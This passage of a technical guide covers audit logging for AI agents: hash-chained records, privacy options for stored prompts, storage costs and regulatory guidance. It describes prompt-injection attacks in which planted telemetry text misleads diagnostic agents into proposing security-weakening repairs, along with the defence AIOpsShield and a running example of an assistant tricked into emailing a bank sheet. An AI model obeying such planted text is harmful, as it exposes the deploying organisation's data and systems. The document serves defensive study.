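A hash chain makes changes to stored records visible. Each record includes the previous record's hash, and the harness computes the new record's hash from its contents and that earlier hash. The table shows three consecutive records from the mail example, with invented and shortened hashes.

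| Record | Contents | Previous record's hash | This record's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| call-2 | Search shared documents | 3d50 | a41c |
| call-3 | Open the bank-details sheet | a41c | 7be2 |
| call-4 | Send the sheet to the outside address | 7be2 | c093 |

Suppose someone edits call-3 to name a harmless file. A checking program recomputes the hash of call-3 and gets, say, 15f8, but call-4 still contains 7be2. If someone deletes call-3, call-4 refers to a record that no longer exists.

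No record follows call-4, so the chain would not reveal a change to it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the final event. The researchers then computed one combined hash for every 100 events, which exposed tampering with the final event too. That event's batch was already complete, so events in an unfinished batch can probably still be changed undetected until the batch closes.

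A more capable attacker could edit call-3 and then recompute every later hash, producing a valid chain, because an ordinary hash involves no secret. The company can detect this only if it has stored an earlier hash somewhere the attacker can't change. Bindschaedler and colleagues write each batch's hash to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Their system detected all ten rewritten histories with this step and none without it. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events, using assumed fees and currency prices.

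Most companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to existing ones is enough for internal audits. Two organisations can also agree on a timestamping service they both trust. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute have made no such agreement. The vendor of a hosted assistant could take a simpler approach and send each customer the latest hash every hour. If the vendor then rewrote older records, the customer could prove it.

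### What a hash chain cannot show

A chain protects the records it contains, but it doesn't show whether an action was never recorded. If the assistant had sent the sheet through a script that no hook or gateway covered, the harness would have written no record for call-4, and the chain would still be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. The best check is still to compare the records with the mail gateway's log, as described earlier for hosted assistants.

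Special hardware could in future prove to an outsider that the gateway is running a known, unmodified program. That would make it harder for an operator to secretly switch off logging. An action could still bypass the gateway through a channel the hardware doesn't cover.

A chain also can't show whether a record was true when the harness wrote it. Someone who controls the machine can add false entries that link together correctly. Only entries from before the takeover remain trustworthy, and only if a copy exists elsewhere.

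### The log as a way in

Many companies now use AI to read security logs, sort alerts and suggest responses, which gives attackers another way to use prompt injection. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) notes that attackers deliberately write many of the fields in a security log, such as the contents of a web request. Once a model reads those fields, the attacker controls part of its prompt. Researchers with an AI Village poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference examined which of these fields make it into a production SIEM and can steer the agents that read it.

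The clearest measurements come from IT operations, where agents read telemetry (logs, performance figures and traces) to diagnose faults and suggest repairs. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider with no account on a system could plant misleading text in its telemetry. The text gave a false explanation for a fault and suggested a repair that would weaken the system's security.

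The researchers ran 180 trials on three test applications, using two kinds of agent, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. GPT-4.1 was somewhat more resistant, but even in the more careful of the two agents it proposed the harmful repair 82% of the time. A separate model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in its judgments in the 20 trials they checked by hand.

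The attack's success depended on its wording. When the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with standard injection phrases, no attack succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious about half the time. The false diagnoses also got past three existing injection detectors. The phishing emails in the first section followed the same pattern.

The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. They often added correct details about the system that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact software version. A person asked to approve the repair would see an explanation that matched the company's own systems, so human approval may protect less here than it appears to.

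These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may resist attacks better. The success rate also counts proposed repairs, which a person might still reject. But an attacker can try repeatedly, so even a much lower rate would be a problem for an agent that acts without approval.

### Removing outside text before an AI reads the log

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, replaces text from outsiders with neutral labels before the agent sees it.

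1. Before deployment, it runs tests on the application to find which telemetry fields can contain outside text.
2. It builds a template for each kind of entry that marks those fields as untrusted.
3. When the agent requests telemetry, it replaces each untrusted value with a label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused several errors.
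4. It leaves the original logs unchanged for human analysts.

None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place, and they report that the agents could still do their work. The defence has gaps where the tests miss a field or where log entries have no regular structure. A model writes some of the templates, so the researchers advise checking them by hand. They also evaluated the defence using their own attacks, and an attacker who knew about it would look for fields it had missed.

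Replacing text with a label works well for telemetry because an agent rarely needs a user's exact words to diagnose a fault. In agent records, though, the attacker's email is the main evidence. A label would keep the email from misleading an AI analyst, but the analyst couldn't then explain why the assistant had sent the sheet.

A company can instead give the AI analyst the same kind of description that the judging model received in the previous section, without the email's text, and then have a person open seg-11. If the company wants a model to read the email, that model should have no tools and no power to close the alert, to limit the damage if the email misleads it.

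### Keeping prompts private

The assistant's records could contain salaries, medical details in a colleague's email and customers' account numbers. If the records were stored in the SIEM, every analyst with access to it could read them. The table compares four ways to limit this exposure.

| Method | Detections that still work | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Rules about labels, approvals, unusual tools and sharing outside the company | Any check of wording or exact values |
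| Keyed hashes of values and segments | The above, plus exact matches between a tool call and the text the agent read | Near matches, paraphrases and encoded data |
| Redacted text | The above if placeholders are consistent, plus judging the wording of a request | The real values, and exact reruns |
| Encrypted text, opened when needed | Checks run before encryption, and every check after decryption | Searching text across all runs |

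**Metadata** alone is enough for some detections. In Mishra and Sharad's design, an analyst can find files that left the company by filtering one delegation's records for "share" actions with an external direction. In the mail example, this filter would find the message to the attacker without showing anyone the email or the sheet.

Well-organised fields also make searches more precise. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and searched for the related policy check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of structured fields returned just the relevant entry. A mature SIEM would probably do better than their plain log. Metadata can still be private, since a file name such as "redundancy list" reveals a lot on its own.

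**Keyed hashes** let the SIEM compare values that it can't read. With an ordinary hash, someone could recover an account number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. A computer can quickly try all ten billion ten-digit numbers. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key that the harness keeps, so an analyst without the key can't do this.

In the mail example, the harness would extract the addresses from each segment, hash them with the key and add the hashes to the segment record. It would also hash and record the recipient's address when the assistant sent the sheet. A rule could then detect that the recipient's hash matched one from seg-11 and none from any other segment. Hashing whole emails in this way would also show which other employees' assistants had read the same message. But hashes match only when the text is identical, so the harness should standardise capital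 letters before hashing. The method would still miss an address that only resembled a trusted one.

**Redaction** replaces names, addresses and numbers with placeholders and keeps the rest of the text. An analyst could still read the invented finance policy in the attacker's email. If the harness uses the same placeholder for the same value throughout, as AIOpsShield does, the analyst could also see that "Address#7" appeared in the email and again as the recipient. But redaction software may miss a description that identifies someone without naming them.

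**Encryption** keeps all the evidence but restricts who can read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the chained records separately from the encrypted text and give each event its own key. An auditor examining three events receives three keys and can't read the others. The auditor can also check that the decrypted text matches the hash in the chain. If the encrypted text is lost and there is no backup, the chain proves only that the text once existed.

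This method computes each event's key from a key for its batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can open the whole batch. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because the key can be computed again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the company must destroy or replace the batch key, but they don't claim that this satisfies European data-protection law in every case. Their design also computes each batch key from a master secret, so someone who kept that secret could recreate the deleted key. A company that expects deletion requests should therefore generate its batch keys at random.

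They also leave out the model's reasoning, because it varies between models and can contain private information, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. That would remove the stated reason, which an earlier section recommended storing as a clue. If the contract allows logging, a company can encrypt the reasoning with the rest of the text.

A reasonable combination is to run the checks that need text inside the harness, while the text is in memory. The harness then sends the results to the SIEM with the metadata and keyed hashes, and stores the full text encrypted in a separate system. An analyst who receives Friday's alert would ask to open the manager's request, seg-11 and the message to the attacker. The security team could hold the encrypted text and the privacy office the keys, so neither could read employees' mail without the other. Shah and Kathrotia describe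 a similar separation in a national identity system for agents, where two public agencies hold the information needed to identify an agent's owner.

### How much space the records need

The way a company stores prompts affects cost far more than the size of its audit records does. Each model call includes the whole context again, so logging every full prompt stores the same text many times.

Suppose a run makes 200 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The first prompt has 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 200,000. For *n* calls that each add *a* tokens:

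tokens stored with full prompts = *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens stored with each segment once = *a* × *n*

The first method stores 20.1 million tokens (about 80 MB), and the second stores 200,000 (0.8 MB). Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the first figure and doubles the second. Compaction would reduce the difference by shortening later prompts.

The next table adds the measured sizes of three kinds of record. It assumes one tool call and one result for each model call.

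| What the company stores | One run | 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every full prompt | 80 MB | 800 GB |
| Each segment once | 0.8 MB | 8 GB |
| Shah and Kathrotia's records of each tool call and result | 0.23 MB | 2.3 GB |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' event records | 0.10 MB | 1.0 GB |
| Mishra and Sharad's extra gateway fields | 0.05 MB | 0.5 GB |

Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes across all eight kinds of transfer, from 421 for an observation to 711 for an action. Those figures come from a test program. Real records could be much larger, because the format lists every input segment with its identifier, hash and labels, and 524 bytes has room for only a few segments. In the run above, the 200 prompts contain 20,100 segments if each call adds one. Listing them at 40 bytes each would take 0.8 MB, as much space as the text itself. The harness can avoid this by recording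 only the segments added or removed since the previous call, which is enough to rebuild any prompt.

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their 512 bytes per event as added storage, but the plain log they compared it with already used 272 bytes, so the increase is 240 bytes. This is close to the 247 bytes that Mishra and Sharad measured for their gateway.

Many SIEM contracts charge by the volume of data received, so the choice of method affects the price. At a hypothetical $3 per GB, sending full prompts to the SIEM would cost $2,400 a day, and sending Shah and Kathrotia's records would cost about $7. The segment text can go to cheaper storage, where six months of it would take up about 1.5 TB, compared with about 146 TB for full prompts.

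For agents that work from screenshots, Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving the full images for a thousand transfers takes hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for text records. A company can save space by storing only the parts of each image that changed. It should test whether an investigator can still reconstruct what was on the screen, since an attacker's message might occupy a small part of it.

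### How much time recording takes

Recording adds little delay. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, it typically took 12.5 to 22.1 millionths of a second for seven of the eight transfers. Recording compaction, the eighth, took 81.6 millionths because the harness compares the identifiers before and after the summary. Recording the 200 tool calls and 200 results in the run above would take less than a hundredth of a second in total.

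In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording a typical event took 0.048 milliseconds, compared with 0.02 for their plain log. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds, because the program signed a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. It could sign in the background instead of making the agent wait.

Checks that call a model take much longer, often several seconds, which is another reason to reserve them for sensitive actions and suspicious runs. Both sets of timings come from small tests, and Mishra and Sharad expect their gateway's overhead to rise at production volumes.

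### What the law and official guidance require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require cryptographic protection for the records. Under Articles 19 and 26, the providers and users of such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

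The manager's assistant probably isn't high-risk, since that category covers uses such as selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. An agent that ranked applicants from their emailed CVs would probably be high-risk. Even then, its log could meet a general duty to record events without showing which email influenced a ranking.

Government guidance is more specific about AI inputs. *SIEM・SOCでプロンプトインジェクションとシャドーAIを検知する方法 NIST・NCSC・INCDから監視設計を整理* (三村, 2026), a Japanese guide for security teams, compares documents from the US agencies NIST and CISA, the UK's NCSC and Israel's National Cyber Directorate (INCD). According to the guide, the NCSC recommends logging prompts and queries and watching for abnormal inputs. NIST asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and identifies prompt injection as a risk, while the INCD recommends listing each system's components.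 Together, the documents also call for monitoring AI systems' outputs and behaviour, and for managing prompts and logs as assets that need protection.

None of the agencies supplies ready-made SIEM queries, so 三村 suggests several patterns to look for. One is an AI system that reads confidential data and sends something outside right after, as in the mail example. Another is an unusual tool call after the system reads outside content. Detecting either pattern requires the link between inputs and actions described in earlier sections, and a company could log every prompt without recording that link.

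The guide also covers AI services that employees use without approval. The company has no harness or gateway records for these, so it has to rely on web proxy, sign-in, DLP and browser logs. These logs can show that an employee uploaded a file to a service, but not what the service did with it.

It suggests starting with an inventory of AI services, then covering unapproved use, then transfers of sensitive data, and monitoring agents' prompts and tool calls last. That order suits a company whose staff mostly use chat assistants. A company that already lets agents read outside mail and send messages should start recording their inputs and tool calls as soon as the inventory identifies the agents, because it can't recreate those records after an attack.
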